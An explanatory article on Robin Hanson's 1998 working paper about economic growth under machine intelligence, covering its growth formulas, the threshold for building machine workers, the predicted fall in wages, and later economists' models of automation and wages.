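# Robin Hanson's model of economic growth given machine intelligence

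## The paper's question and the economy it models

In his 1998 working paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the American economist Robin Hanson models what happens to growth, wages and population once machines can do human jobs and investors can build as many of them as they want. In the paper's main numerical example, annual growth in world output rises from 4.3% to 45%, while human wages fall as fast as computer prices, which halve every two years.

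Machine intelligence here means any machine that can take over a human worker's job. It might be a programmed artificial intelligence or an "upload", a computer simulation of the connections between neurons in a particular human brain. Hanson uses the same equations for both.

### Why machines could raise wages and later lower them

Economists have known since at least 1821, when David Ricardo wrote about the question, that machines able to replace workers directly could have drastic effects on wages and population. Since then, machines have mostly raised the demand for labor, especially skilled labor, and computers seem, if anything, to have strengthened this pattern. Hanson cites a 1977 work by Herbert Simon for the standard view among economists that the pattern will continue indefinitely. John Maynard Keynes and Wassily Leontief instead forecast that machines would eventually replace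 most human labor. Many computer and robotics researchers agreed, comparing workers to horses, which carriages made more useful before cars took over their work.

Hanson distinguishes a machine's effect on the job it fills from its effect on all other jobs. A machine complements a worker if it makes that worker's labor more valuable, and substitutes for the worker if it does the same job instead. If a hospital buys a good scheduling program, a surgeon's hour becomes more valuable because less of it is wasted, but the clerk who used to keep the schedule loses the job. Hanson assumes that throughout the economy, jobs complement one another and a machine can replace a person within any one job.

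The balance depends on how many jobs machines do. While machines do few jobs, most people gain from them and wages rise with output. Once they do most jobs, little human work is left for them to complement, and wages can fall. Because wages rise in the model's early phase, two centuries of rising wages are weak evidence about whether the later phase will come.

### History of the paper

On 30 September 1998, Hanson announced the paper as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technology-minded futurists. He was then a health policy scholar at Berkeley. According to his vita, *Robin D. Hanson*, he had worked on machine learning at Lockheed and Bayesian statistics at NASA before earning a doctorate at Caltech. He gives his reason for writing on a page called *The Economics of Science Fiction*, where he complains that futurists combine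 reasonable physics with "laughable economic assumptions", while economists looking far ahead ignore specific technologies.

Hanson revised the text after the announcement. In the first abstract, he described machines that substitute for labor "rather than complement" it. In the later one, machines do both, and he added that the results hold when automation comes gradually and when the model separates hardware, software and education from other capital. Within days of the announcement, a list member, Doug Bailey, suggested that Hanson try a model in which growth drives technology. Hanson included a short example of one in the later text and thanked Bailey.

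Sources give different dates for the paper. Hanson's list of unpublished papers, *Robin Hanson's Working Papers with Abstracts*, has "Aug.? '98", and his science fiction page has October 1998. Later authors usually cite it as 2001, including Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* and Trammell and Korinek (2023) in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. No journal seems to have published it. Hanson was at one point revising it for the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, but his vita, which runs to 2022, lists no journal for it and classes it as neither peer reviewed nor edited. The paper had 69 citations by April 2022.

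### The economics behind the model

Growth economists describe an economy with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with all else fixed. If nine bakers make 900 loaves a day and ten make 960, the tenth baker's marginal product is 60 loaves a day. In a competitive market, marginal product sets pay. An employer who paid the tenth baker more than the value of 60 loaves a day would lose money on the hire, and one who paid less would lose the baker to a rival.

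Hanson uses the Cobb-Douglas production function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. With a power of 0.25 on labor, 10% more labor yields about 2.4% more output. Because of the multiplication, more of any one input raises the marginal product of all the others, so the inputs are complements by construction.

The powers also determine the returns to scale, or how much output grows when every input doubles. If the powers add up to one, output doubles and returns are constant. In Hanson's example, the powers are 0.25 for labor, 0.5 for ordinary capital and 0.02 for ordinary computers, which add up to 0.77. Doubling every input then multiplies output by 2^0.77, or about 1.71, so returns are diminishing.

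For his main results, Hanson treats technology as exogenous, meaning that it improves at a rate set outside the model. General know-how improves by 1% a year, and computers get cheaper on a fixed schedule. Technology would be endogenous if its rate of improvement depended on something inside the model, such as accumulated experience of production.

### The simplest model

The starting point is the Solow-Swan model, the textbook account of growth through capital accumulation and better technology. Hanson adds computers to it:

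Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

L = H + U

Y is output per year, and A is the level of general technology. M is the stock of ordinary computers, which help people work, and K is all other capital, from factories and roads to education. Labor, L, is the sum of human labor H and machine labor U, because a unit of one is a perfect substitute for a unit of the other. M enters the output equation by multiplication, so ordinary computers complement both kinds of labor.

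In this model, labor's marginal product is Y_L = αY/L, or α times output per worker. Likewise, Y_K = βY/K and Y_M = γY/M. (Hanson's text misprints the γ in the last formula as α.) If every unit of labor earns its marginal product, total wages come to αY, which is why economists call α labor's product share. The shares sum to 0.77, so paying every input its marginal product uses only 77% of output. The model does not assign the other 23% to anyone, so Hanson treats the shares as lower bounds on what each input earns.

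People can consume output or turn it into more capital:

Y = C + K′ + P(M′ + U′)

C is consumption, and a prime marks the yearly increase in a stock. One unit of output makes one unit of ordinary capital. A unit of computer capital costs P units of output, whether it goes into an ordinary computer or a machine worker. Computers get their own term only because their price has fallen much faster than other prices. Software counts as part of M if its price falls like hardware's, and otherwise as part of K.

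In this model, machine workers are possible from the start, but at a price nobody would pay, so there is no particular year in which somebody invents machine intelligence. When Bailey suggested that AI managers and financial agents might change how well firms use capital, Hanson replied (5 October 1998) that a lower price of computation already covers this. Treating advances in machine intelligence as a fall in the price of computation is a convenient but strong simplification. If the obstacle to machine workers is that nobody knows how to write the software, their price need not follow the price of chips.

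### What a computer must earn

To determine how much investors spend on each kind of capital, Hanson assumes that they demand an interest rate I and keep buying any asset that returns more than I until its return falls to I. An investor can give up one unit of consumption for a unit of ordinary capital, hold it for a while and then turn it back into consumption, so the unit's yearly product, Y_K, must equal I.

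A computer loses value while its owner holds it. Say an investor buys one at price P and gives it up after a short time Δt, when the going price is P(Δt). The output collected in between must cover the purchase price less the resale value, discounted for interest:

Y_M · Δt ≈ P − P(Δt) · e^(−IΔt)

Write g_P for the growth rate of the computer price. Over a short time the right-hand side comes to P(I − g_P)Δt, and dividing by Δt leaves

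Y_M = P(I − g_P)

Since the price is falling, g_P is negative, and subtracting it raises the required return. A price that halves every two years has a continuous growth rate of −0.693/2, or −34.7% a year. Suppose interest is 10% and the computer costs $1,000. It must then earn about $447 a year: $100 to cover interest and $347 to cover the fall in price, which the buyer could have avoided by waiting. If prices were stable, it would need to earn only $100.

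### When machine workers become worth building

A machine worker costs the same as any other unit of computer capital, so it too must earn P(I − g_P). What it can earn is the marginal product of labor, the same as a human's wage. This gives the adoption threshold:

- While Y_L < P(I − g_P), nobody builds machine workers. U is zero, all labor is human, and the wage is αY/H, which rises whenever output per person rises.
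- When αY/H reaches P(I − g_P), machine workers start to pay. From then on investors build them at whatever rate keeps Y_L equal to Y_M. If labor earned more, they would shift money from ordinary computers to machine workers, and if it earned less, they would shift it back.

After the threshold, then, the wage is tied to the price of computers, and a later section follows it down.

In a made-up example of the waiting effect, a human earns $40,000 a year and the interest rate is 10%, as before. If machine prices were stable, a machine able to do that person's job would be worth building at $400,000. If prices halve every two years, investors wait until the machine costs about $89,600, a little over four years after its price reaches $400,000.

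The two sides of the inequality converge, almost entirely because computer prices fall. In Hanson's example, output per person grows by 2.8% a year before the threshold, while the required return falls by 34.7% a year. At these rates, a machine worker that costs a thousand times too much would become cost-effective in about 18 years.

The economy can reach the threshold even if machines never get cheaper. Trammell and Korinek build a model on this part of Hanson's paper in which the cost of a robot stays constant. General technology improves, capital accumulates and wages rise until turning equipment into robots becomes profitable. If capital's exponent in the production function is one third, that happens once capital per worker exceeds half the cost of a robot. On this argument, machines that can do all work at some price, however high, will eventually be worth building, and falling computer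 prices only make this happen sooner.

### What the model assumes

| Assumption | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Output less than doubles when all inputs double | Slows growth; Hanson calls it conservative |
| Technology and computer prices improve at fixed outside rates | Slows growth; Hanson calls it conservative |
| New capital of every kind is ready at once | Speeds the change |
| Capital never wears out | Brings adoption forward |
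| The number of machine workers can grow as fast as demand | Speeds growth greatly |
| Interest stays constant while growth is steady | Allows steady-growth solutions |
| Markets are competitive and investors use every profitable opening | Ties wages to computer prices after the threshold |
| Human population grows at a fixed rate, with fixed working hours | Minor |
| All kinds of capital take the same mix of inputs to make | Simplifies the algebra |
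| No new kinds of jobs appear | Unclear |
| Governments do not intervene | Unclear |

Hanson chose exogenous technology partly because he wanted to "avoid the accusation that I cooked my big growth speedup implications", as he told Bailey (5 October 1998). Endogenous models easily produce big changes in growth rates, and economists agree less about how to build them. Diminishing returns also keep growth from accelerating indefinitely, which gives the model a steady rate to report. They are still a conservative assumption, because growth theorists often prefer constant or increasing returns. Trammell and Korinek take constant returns as their standard case and put the share of natural resources in output below 5%. The 23% that Hanson's inputs leave over is a generous allowance by comparison, if it stands for land and other things nobody can make more of.

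Hanson attributes the jump in growth to the assumption of an unlimited supply of machine workers, together with the fast improvement of computers. Joe Jenkins, another reader on the mailing list, immediately doubted this assumption because machine minds might not put up with thousands of copies of themselves and politics might stop the whole process. Hanson answered (1 October 1998) that the first step is to see what happens without intervention, after which people can discuss which interventions are likely or desirable. That is a fair way to begin, but it means the 45% figure is for a world without intervention. Jenkins also asked whether the model assumes that machines are slaves, and Hanson replied that it makes no difference. Whoever pays for a machine worker has to recover the money from its wages, and can do so as its owner or as its creditor.

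The assumptions that production is instant and capital never wears out look less serious. Erdil and Besiroglu added investment delays of a few years to a similar model, one with constant returns and fixed hardware prices, and the predicted growth rate dropped only slightly. A machine that loses a fraction δ of its capacity each year must earn P(I + δ − g_P). If δ is 20%, the price threshold falls from $89,600 to about $61,900, which computers would reach roughly one year later if their price halves every two years.

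## Why growth speeds up when machines can do human jobs

In Hanson's model, labor grows only as fast as the human population until the adoption threshold is reached. After that, investors can add machine workers as fast as is profitable. The effect on growth follows from the production function and the return each kind of capital must earn.

### The growth equation

When output is a product of inputs raised to powers, its growth rate is the sum of the inputs' growth rates, each multiplied by its power:

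g_Y = g_A + α·g_L + β·g_K + γ·g_M

Hanson looks for steady growth, in which these rates and the interest rate all stay constant. The required returns then determine how fast each stock grows:

- Ordinary capital earns βY/K, which must equal the interest rate I. If I is constant, K has to grow exactly as fast as output, so g_K = g_Y.
- Ordinary computers earn γY/M, which must equal P(I − g_P). That required return falls as fast as the computer price, so g_M = g_Y − g_P. Since g_P is negative, the stock of computers grows faster than output.

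Before the threshold, all labor is human and g_L = g_H. Substituting these rates and solving for g_Y gives

g_Y = (g_A + α·g_H − γ·g_P) / (1 − β − γ)

After the threshold, a machine worker must earn the same as an ordinary computer, so labor also grows at g_Y − g_P. Human population growth drops out, because investors build however many machine workers it takes to reach that rate:

g_Y = (g_A − (α + γ)·g_P) / (1 − α − β − γ)

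The change alters the role of labor's share, α, in two parts of the growth formula. In the numerator, α used to multiply slow population growth and now multiplies the fast fall in computer prices. In the denominator, α now raises the growth rate by strengthening the feedback from output to investment. Suppose better technology adds 1% to output. Investors then add 1% to every stock that keeps pace with output, which raises output again. With Hanson's example shares, those stocks have a combined share of 0.52 before the threshold, so the second round adds 0.52%, the third adds 0.27%, and all rounds together add about 2.1%. After the threshold, the combined share is 0.77 and the total is 4.3%.

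Neither formula contains the interest rate. Its level affects how much capital the economy holds, but any constant rate gives the same growth.

### Hanson's numerical example

Hanson's example adds human population growth of 1.5% a year to the values already given: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, g_A = 1% and g_P = −34.7%.

Before: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / 0.48 = 2.07% / 0.48 = 4.3%

After: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / 0.23 = 10.4% / 0.23 = 45%

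World output doubles every 16 years in the first case and every 18 months in the second. The growth rates are continuous, so the 45% rate in the second case compounds to about 57% over a full year.

Before the threshold, ordinary computers have a share of only 0.02, but their price falls so fast that they account for about 40% of technological progress. After the threshold, falling computer prices supply 9.4 of the 10.4 percentage points in the numerator. The numerator is then five times as large as before, and the feedback from investment roughly doubles the effect, making growth about ten times faster.

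### How much depends on cheaper computers

Hanson does not work out how much of the speedup comes from cheaper computers and how much from the unlimited supply of machine workers. Other rates of price decline, put into his two formulas, help to separate the two causes. Only the last row of this table comes from the paper:

| Computer prices | Growth before | Growth after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
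| Stay constant | 2.9% | 4.3% | 1.5 times |
| Halve every four years | 3.6% | 25% | 6.9 times |
| Halve every two years | 4.3% | 45% | 10.5 times |

With these shares, an unlimited supply of machine workers raises growth by only half if their price never falls. Before the threshold, halving the price of computers every two years adds only 1.4 percentage points to growth. Growth jumps to 45% only when both happen, because falling computer prices affect a large share of output only when machines can do human jobs.

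The makeup of a machine worker therefore matters. In the last of the paper's three models, Hanson separates hardware from software and lets only hardware prices fall unusually fast. The growth equation keeps its form, but if half of labor's 0.25 share went to software that got cheaper no faster than ordinary capital, it would give 26% growth after the threshold instead of 45%. The same would hold if robot bodies made up half the cost and their price did not fall.

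### Returns to scale

Growth after the threshold is also very sensitive to the denominator, 1 − α − β − γ, which measures how strongly returns diminish. Hanson raises all three shares by 20% and lowers the growth of general technology, so that growth before the threshold stays where it was. The shares now add up to 0.924:

(0.34% + 0.324 × 34.7%) / 0.076 = 11.6% / 0.076 = 152%

Output then doubles in less than six months. The numerator has hardly changed, so almost all of the extra growth comes from the denominator shrinking to a third of its former size.

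When returns to capital diminish only weakly, growth can speed up even if machines never get cheaper. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which natural resources have a 5% share of output and automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95%. Steady growth equals the rate of technological improvement divided by one minus capital's share, so it rises from 1.5 times that rate to 20 times. The modest 4.3% in the first row of the table above therefore depends on Hanson's cautious choice to leave 23% of output outside the three shares.

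If the shares add up to exactly one, the denominator is zero and growth keeps accelerating as long as technology improves or computers get cheaper. Trammell and Korinek describe a robot population that doubles in one year, triples in the next and continues to speed up, because each robot can build more robots than the year before. If technology and computer prices stayed constant, growth could be steady, at a rate that depended on how much people saved.

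Hanson's main result doesn't require constant or increasing returns, since growth in his example reaches 45% with diminishing returns. Davidson (2021) emphasizes a different mechanism in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, written for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. In the models he favors, output feeds back into capital and technology with increasing returns, so the growth rate keeps rising, whereas Hanson's economy moves from one steady rate to another. Potlogea and Ho (2025) also point out in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, under constant returns, the number of AI workers could grow fast enough to produce explosive growth, which Davidson defines as world output growing by more than 30% a year.

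### Jobs that only people can do

Some jobs might stay human however cheap machines become. Hanson's example is status: customers may pay extra for service from a real person. Write α̃ for the part of labor's share that stays with people. The rest joins the computers' share, making it γ̃ = γ + α − α̃, and the growth equation becomes

g_Y = (g_A + α̃·g_H − γ̃·g_P) / (1 − β − γ̃)

If people keep a share of 0.05, the formula gives 31% growth and output doubles every 27 months, compared with 18 months when machines can do everything. At a share of 0.15, growth falls to 14% and output doubles about every five years, which is still more than three times as fast as before the threshold.

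The slowdown is this mild partly because the model uses a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies human work by the other inputs, so output can rise without limit while the number of human workers barely changes. If customers or firms needed human work in nearly fixed proportion to other inputs, even a small human-only sector could slow the whole economy. Hanson does not test that case in his variation.

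### Technology that improves with production

In another variation, Hanson makes technology endogenous through learning by doing, in which producers get better at making things as they make more of them. General technology rises with the total output produced so far, raised to a power φ. The computer price falls in the same way with accumulated experience of computers, with a power ψ. Under steady growth, a running total grows at the same rate as the quantity it adds up, so

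g_A = φ·g_Y

−g_P = ψ·g_M

(The paper has g_Y in the second line, which is a slip, but its final formula is right.) Since g_M = g_Y − g_P, the second line becomes −g_P = g_Y·ψ/(1 − ψ). The growth equation is then

g_Y = α̃·g_H / (1 − β − φ − γ̃/(1 − ψ))

Hanson chooses φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89 because they reproduce the original example, in which general technology improves 1% a year, computer prices halve every two years, and output doubles every 16 years. When he then lowers the human share from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months. (The 13-month figure uses the unrounded values of φ and ψ; the rounded ones give about 15 months.) If technology instead improves on a fixed schedule, the same change shortens the doubling time only to 14 years. At a human share of 0.24, steady growth is no longer possible.

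Growth speeds up because of the term γ̃/(1 − ψ), which multiplies the computers' share by about nine when ψ is 0.89. When output grows by 1%, the stock of computers grows by about 9%, because investors spend more on them and the added experience makes each one cheaper. Whether growth stays steady depends on the sum β + φ + γ̃/(1 − ψ), which is 0.913 at the start, 0.994 when the human share is 0.241, and 1.003 when it is 0.24. Once the sum passes one, each round of growth sets off a larger one. The production function still has diminishing returns to its inputs, but learning creates increasing returns to the inputs that growth itself supplies.

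The 13-month figure is fragile because it arises where the denominator is almost zero and depends on a value of ψ close to one, where small differences have large effects. At that growth rate, computer prices would also have to halve every seven weeks. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) estimates the same kind of exponent for 51 technologies, including transistors (0.85), DRAM memory chips (0.68) and hard disks (0.91). Hanson's 0.89 is within the range of these three, but their multipliers, 1/(1 − ψ), run from about 3 to 11.

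Past prices provide little evidence about whether experience or the passage of time makes technology cheaper. When production grows at a steady rate, as it has for most of these technologies, both explanations predict the same price trend. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* reports a test in which forecasts based on experience were only slightly more accurate than forecasts based on time alone, even though they used the true future production figures. Hanson's two versions of technology therefore fit the past about equally well, but after the same small step in automation, one gives a doubling time of 14 years and the other 13 months.

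Growth is less sensitive to ψ when machines take over all human jobs. The three shares add up to 0.77, so a φ of 0.23 brings the total to one even without learning in computer production. With these values, any such learning makes growth accelerate without limit. Models of this kind can imply infinite output within a finite time, which Davidson lists as an objection to them. Some limit outside the model would have to stop the acceleration before then.

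### Depreciation and investment

Hanson leaves out depreciation. Adding it at a constant rate would not change steady growth rates, because it would raise required returns just as a higher interest rate would, and neither growth formula contains the interest rate. It would only delay the threshold and reduce the amount of capital the economy holds.

Investors require a higher interest rate to fund faster growth. Hanson mentions logarithmic utility as one case in which interest stays constant under steady growth. With this utility, a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to rich and poor investors, and the interest rate equals the investors' discount rate plus the growth rate of their consumption. The paper gives no discount rate, but if it were 3% a year, interest would be 7.3% before the threshold and 48% after it.

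These rates determine how much of its output the economy must invest. Ordinary capital is worth βY/I and grows at g_Y, so it takes a fraction β·g_Y/I of output. Ordinary computers take a fraction γ(g_Y − g_P)/(I − g_P). After the threshold, α + γ replaces γ in this formula to include machine workers.

| Share of output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Invested in ordinary capital | 29% | 47% |
| Invested in computers and machine workers | 2% | 26% |
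| Total invested | 31% | 73% |
| Consumed | 69% | 27% |

No large economy invests close to 73% of its output. China invests 41% and the United States 22%, according to World Bank data republished in Factshot's *How much of the economy goes to investment*. Those figures leave out education, which Hanson counts as capital, but including it would not close the gap.

However, the 73% depends heavily on preferences. Trammell and Korinek use a more general rule, in which the interest rate is the discount rate plus η times the growth of consumption. A higher η means people are less willing to give up consumption now for more later. Logarithmic utility is the case η = 1. At η = 2, investment rises from 20% of output to 41%, and interest after the threshold is 93%. Growth is 45% in both cases.

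The economy could not move from one steady growth rate to the other immediately. With logarithmic utility, all capital together is worth 6.9 years of output before the threshold and 1.4 years in the later steady state. The ratio of output to capital must therefore rise about fivefold during the transition, and Hanson's formulas do not show how long that takes.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the transition itself. A planner chooses how much to save, production has constant returns, and expanding the capital stock quickly adds extra costs. In the default run, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, similar to the 26% for computers and machine workers in the table. Accounting for uncertainty about how far automation can go and for benefits that AI developers cannot capture lowers the share to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that actual investment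 was far smaller and that they cannot identify the main reason.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates would be high. Real rates over 30 to 50 years are low, so they conclude that either such AI is far off or markets are badly wrong. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) weakens this inference with a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero, while the extra return on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Hanson's model has no uncertainty and so only one interest rate. In an uncertain world, investors would compare machine workers with other risky assets, whose returns could be high even while safe bonds paid almost nothing.

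## What happens to wages, machine numbers and human incomes

In Hanson's example, wages grow with output per person before the adoption threshold, at 2.8% a year, and double every 25 years. After the threshold, a person earns what a machine worker must earn, P(I − g_P). If the interest rate is constant, the wage falls at the same rate as the computer price, halving every two years, while output grows by 45% a year.

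Suppose a worker earns $40,000 when machine workers first become worth building. Ten years later, the same work pays $1,250. The wage halves every two years, and each halving reverses 25 years of earlier growth.

Wages could hold up for a while if interest rates rose quickly, because a machine has to earn more when its buyer demands a higher return. If interest rises from 7.3% to 48%, as in the earlier example with logarithmic utility, a machine must earn 83% of its price each year instead of 42%. This one-time increase offsets only about two years of falling computer prices.

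### The machine population

After the threshold, total labor grows at g_Y − g_P, which is 45% plus 34.7%, or about 80% a year, and doubles about every ten months. After ten years at this rate, there would be about 2,500 machine workers for every human worker. Output grows more slowly than labor, so consumption per intelligence, counting both people and machines, falls by 34.7% a year.

Hanson calls the way wages behave in the model Malthusian. Thomas Malthus argued that population grows whenever wages exceed the cost of living, until the extra workers push wages back down. Investors in the model likewise add machine workers whenever wages exceed the cost of another machine. But the cost of building and financing a machine keeps falling, so wages can drop below what a human needs to survive.

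### Human income from capital

Human incomes can still grow rapidly, because a machine's earnings go to the people who paid for it. If humans keep a constant fraction of all capital, including their claims on machine wages, their income from it grows as fast as output. Income per person then grows about 43.5% a year, doubling every 19 months.

This describes humans as a group. The model does not divide capital among individuals, whose incomes would differ enormously. Someone who receives $10,000 a year from capital at the threshold would receive about $900,000 a year ten years later if their holdings keep pace with the economy. By then, the wage of a worker who owns nothing would have fallen to $1,250 a year, and they would depend on transfers or charity. They would also have little time to start saving, since wages fall to a quarter of their peak in four years.

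Hanson also considers how long people would choose to work if they valued consumption, leisure and work itself. Once wages are negligible compared with capital income, people work shorter hours, and only for the satisfaction of working. But his formula implies that people with no capital would choose the same hours no matter how low wages fell, because all their consumption comes from wages.

### Services that only people can provide

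Wages rise with output if owners of capital want services that only humans can provide. If these services keep a constant share α̃ of output, the wage is α̃Y/H. With a share of 0.05, wages grow by almost 30% a year, nearly as fast as output.

Wages would still fall first. At the threshold, human-only services employ only a fifth of the workforce, and as long as other people do jobs that machines can also do, the cost of machines sets everyone's wage. Wages stop falling once everyone has moved into human-only work. At the model's steady growth rates, that takes about two years, by which time wages have halved. They recover within another two and a half years.

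### Automating one job at a time

In the simplest model, machines start competing for every job at once. Hanson's second model has a continuum of jobs, numbered θ from 0 to 1:

ln Y = ln A + β ln K + ρ ∫ ln f(θ) dθ

f(θ) = a(θ)·h(θ) + m(θ)

Here f(θ) is the amount of work done in job θ, h and m are the human and machine labor in it, and ρ is the combined exponent of all the jobs. The human advantage, a(θ), is the number of machines one person can replace in that job. Jobs are numbered in order of this advantage, so a(θ) rises with θ.

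The solution takes three steps:

1. Every person earns the same wage, and every machine earns the same return. A job can use both only if the wage is exactly a(θ) times the machine return. Since a(θ) differs from job to job, this holds for just one, the border job b. Machines do every job below it and people do every job above it.
2. Each job takes an equal share of spending. Machines therefore spread evenly over their jobs, with M/b in each, and people over theirs, with H/(1 − b) in each.
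3. At the border, people and machines must produce the same amount of work, so M/b = a(b)·H/(1 − b), which rearranges to

M/H = a(b)·b/(1 − b)

As computers get cheaper, M grows and the border b moves up. Labor's share of output is ρ(1 − b), so wages grow at the growth rate of output per person minus the rate at which human jobs disappear. Early on, people lose only a small fraction of their jobs each year, and wages rise. Near the end, moving the border from 0.98 to 0.99 halves people's remaining jobs.

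Recent evidence fits the early phase of Hanson's model. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that further automation would still raise wages while reducing labor's share of income in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries. They attribute 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labor share. Their model has constant returns and doesn't reach the point where machines can do everything.

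In Hanson's example of how fast the border could move, the human advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. As machines go from 25% to 75% of jobs, the ratio of machine jobs to human jobs, b/(1 − b), rises ninefold and the human advantage, a(b), triples, so the number of machines per person must rise 27-fold. A factor of three comes from machines doing three times as many jobs, and a factor of four comes from four years of falling computer prices. The remaining factor of 2.25 must come from growth in output per person. Hanson assumes that this growth averages 22% a year, so the whole change takes four years.

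The growth rate in Hanson's example is about eight times the rate before the threshold, but the length of the change does not depend heavily on it. If output per person grew by only 2.8% a year, the change would take just under six years instead of four. The spread in human advantage matters more. If it were a hundredfold instead of threefold, the change would take about ten years even with Hanson's fast growth. Wages fall by a quarter during the change in his example, and by about 60% in the slow-growth version.

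The 22% is also roughly what the model itself produces. Differentiating the production function gives

(1 − β − γ)·g_Y = g_A + α·g_H − γ·g_P + ρ·b′

where α is now ρ(1 − b), γ is ρb, and b′ is the yearly movement of the border. (Hanson's version subtracts a further term for the rise in a(b), which seems to be a slip.) With ρ = 0.27, the combined share in the main example, output grows by about 25% a year when machines do half the jobs and the border moves at the example's average pace.

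Wages need not fall if the human advantage has no upper limit. The wage is always the machine return times a(b), the human advantage at the border, so it holds steady if that advantage doubles every two years. If the advantage doubles each time the share of jobs left to people halves, then with the main example's numbers, wages would eventually grow by about 4% a year. People would still lose half their remaining kinds of jobs every 21 months. If the advantage has a limit, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices. Trammell and Korinek give a reason to expect a limit: human abilities are finite, and machines that match all of them can also do any new job that people could invent.

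The third model separates raw labor from education, and hardware from software. Wages and machine numbers behave as before, except that hardware's share of the work done by hardware and raw human labor replaces b.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find a similar rise and fall in wages without Hanson's Cobb-Douglas assumption. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do every task people can. In their model, tasks are gross complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Labor stays scarce, and wages high, as long as there is more capital for each automated task than labor for each remaining one. If automation proceeds faster than investment, workers move into tasks that machines also do, and a unit of labor earns no more than a unit of capital.

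Wages can fall abruptly. In one calculation, with capital fixed at ten units per worker, wages climb until machines do about 80% of tasks and then drop by about 85%. In simulations with investment where full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three.

If some tasks always remain for people, whether wages keep rising depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages can keep rising if machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, and they rise fastest at 9%. This resembles Hanson's case of unlimited human advantage. Adding a fixed factor, such as land or minerals, holds back investment, so wages can no longer keep rising. When that factor has a 10% share of output, wages peak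 after about ten years, even though automation never finishes.

Capital in this model does not become more efficient at doing human tasks, so wages collapse to a constant level instead of continuing to fall as they do in Hanson's model. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise in wages robust but doubt that anyone can calculate the final level. The same historical data fit other versions of the production function, in which wages after full automation could be far higher.

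### When full automation need not lower wages

Trammell and Korinek find that the long-run path of wages depends on returns to scale and on how closely machines can replace people. Their results for automated production, when technology mainly improves machines, are:

| | Machines replace people easily but imperfectly | Machines replace people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Constant returns to labor and capital | Wages rise rapidly | Wages stagnate |
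| A fixed natural resource also matters | Wages may rise or fall | Wages tend toward zero |

Humanoid robots can be compared to immigrants. If newcomers have the same skills as the existing workforce, wages return to their old level once capital has grown to match the larger workforce. If their skills differ, existing workers as a group gain from trading with them. A lasting fall in wages would need another cause, such as a shortage of land.

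Even a small difference between people and machines can offset the shortage of a fixed resource. Wages rise in this case if the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily machines replace people, is below one divided by the resource's share of output. With a 5% share the limit is 20, at which people and machines are already very close substitutes. With the 23% that Hanson leaves outside his three shares, the limit is 4.3. The sharp fall in wages in Hanson's model therefore depends heavily on machines being perfect substitutes for people within each job.

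In Trammell and Korinek's version of Hanson's adoption model, which has constant returns, wages fall if robots improve much faster than technology in general. If robots get cheaper at Hanson's rate, general technology improves by 1% a year and the exponent on equipment is one third, their formula implies that wages fall by about 10.6% a year, halving every six and a half years instead of every two. The decline is slower because accelerating growth keeps raising the return on capital, and machines have to earn that return.

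Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more favorable result for workers. In his model, computing power can eventually do all work, and wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace a person. This is close to Hanson's rule, but in Restrepo's model the value of a unit of computing power stops falling, because output grows in proportion to computing power and nothing else limits it. Labor's share of income still goes to zero.

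Total wages in this economy never fall below their level before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines a small group of workers who set up a zone without AI and produce as they did before. If they could earn more that way than their current wages, the change would already have happened, because the economy is competitive.

The argument holds only if workers need no scarce resource except their own skill. Restrepo accepts that it fails if the zone must compete for land or other finite inputs, though he expects AGI to expand the supply of many of them. In Hanson's economy, the zone would also have to borrow factories and equipment at an interest rate that could be 48%. *Wages under superintelligence* describes the extreme case. If AI gets more output from every unit of capital, people cannot afford any and earn only what they can produce with their bare hands.

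Restrepo also challenges Hanson's exception for human services. He assumes that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch, for example by giving each patient a team of superhuman therapists. People might keep such work because it is not worth automating, but their pay would have to stay below what the machine alternative would cost. Hanson's exception holds only if customers specifically want a human and would refuse a better machine.

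Wages can also fall suddenly or gradually. If computing power is the constraint, as in Hanson's model, Restrepo finds that total wages rise smoothly toward their final level, with temporary declines for some workers. If software is the constraint and computers are already plentiful, firms automate a task as soon as they know how. Workers' pay then falls immediately when their last protected task is automated.

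### The argument over subsistence wages

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts the chance that wages fall this low at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. In the short run, he argues, AI workers could multiply faster than the railroads, factories and other capital they need, which would lower the value of each worker's labor. Faster innovation could offset this for many years, but technology must eventually approach physical limits, and the scarcity of land and energy would then hold wages down. Human starvation would not shrink the workforce and raise wages again, as starvation did in Malthus's world, because machines could keep working at wages too low to feed a person.

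Tabarrok (2025) had taken the optimistic side two weeks earlier in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. A common argument for that view is that, because of comparative advantage, even people who are worse than machines at everything can gain by specializing in what they do least badly and trading. Barnett answers that this guarantees some gain from trade but no particular wage, so a person could have a job and still be unable to buy enough food.

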